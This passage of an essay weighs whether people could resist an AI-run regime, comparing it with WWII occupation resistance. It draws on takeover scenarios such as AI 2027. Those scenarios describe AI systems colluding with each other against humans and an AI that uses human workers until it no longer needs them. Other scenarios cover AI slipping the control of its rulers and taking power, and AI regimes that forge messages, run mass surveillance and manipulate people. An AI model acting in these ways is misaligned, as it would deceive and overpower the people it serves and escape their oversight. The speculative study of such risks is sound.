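Karnofsky gives a general reason to expect this kind of outcome. He thinks competition between many AIs would not protect people if the AIs' goals differed from human ones and they were willing to work together. That cooperation may be hard to achieve. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the systems jointly design a new AI, and the hardware it runs on, to enforce their bargain rather than relying on each other's word. If real systems could not do this, one of them might want human allies against another, much as Britain wanted guerrillas to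 keep German divisions busy in the Balkans. It might also abandon its human allies when it no longer needed them.

A war between the sponsor and the regime could be very dangerous for the people it was meant to free. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a disease for which only its staff have a vaccine, and most people die.

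None of this is evidence of what real AI systems would do. *AI 2027* compares predicting their strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It claims no particular attachment to this version of events and doesn't recommend its more hopeful ending as a plan.

### If the regime still needed people

The best reason to think people could resist an AI regime without a sponsor is that the regime might depend on their work. French railwaymen unbolted rails and Polish workers spoiled shells with little or no foreign equipment. An AI regime that needed people to run its power stations and build its machines might be vulnerable to similar refusal and sabotage.

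In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the American AI avoids an open coup in late 2027 because people could still shut it down. In 2028 it relies on human workers to build its factories. By the end of that year the new factories in America and China make a million robots a month, and by late 2029 people realise they are obsolete. On this timeline, workers would have perhaps two years in which a strike could do serious damage, and for most of that time they would not know they had a reason to strike.

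The regime might also give people little cause for anger. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* argues that slavery would probably be an inefficient way to get people to work. In *AI 2027*, workers come to the new factories for very high pay, and later almost everyone receives a generous income. Germany's demand for forced labour drove thousands of young Frenchmen into the maquis. An AI regime that did not need forced labour would drive fewer people into resistance, and once it needed no human labour, strikes would not harm it.

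People might therefore have more influence before a regime took hold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) suggests that job losses could produce an "AI-resistance movement" opposed to "AI-loyalists" who benefit from the technology. It points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than those replaced by earlier machines. But these workers would have to act while they still had jobs.

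A regime run by a few people would have a different weakness, because its rulers would have to trust the AI they relied on. They would not need soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, as earlier dictators did. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about small groups using AI to seize power, argues that such rulers could not easily use people to keep the AI under control, so it might take power for itself. The rulers could then fall without the population gaining anything.

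### Surveillance, forged messages and persuasion

An AI regime might also be harder to resist than any wartime occupier. If all of Karnofsky's 300 million copies only watched people, there would be one for every 26 people on earth. Norwegians resisted even though Germany had roughly one soldier in Norway for every seven or eight inhabitants. But many of those soldiers were there in case the Allies landed, and they could not follow everyone's conversations. A worldwide regime would not have to guard against invasion, and it could keep adding copies. Amadori and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI surveillance might make "an unshakable totalitarian regime" possible.

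Even if a sponsor existed, resisters might not be able to tell whether they were in touch with it. The Germans needed captured radios to deceive London, but an AI regime might imitate almost anyone and deceive every resistance group at once. It could also deceive the sponsor by inventing resisters who asked for help. Contact with a foreign power could then do resisters more harm than good.

Persuasion might weaken resistance before anyone looked for a sponsor. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) warns that AI could come to manipulate people so effectively that resistance becomes nearly impossible. In *AI 2027*, even suspicious people often relax after long conversations with the system they distrust. This is speculation, and four years of wartime propaganda did not turn most French people against the Allies. But the German occupiers could not talk privately with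 every French person each day. If an AI regime could do that and win most people over, few would want a sponsor's weapons.
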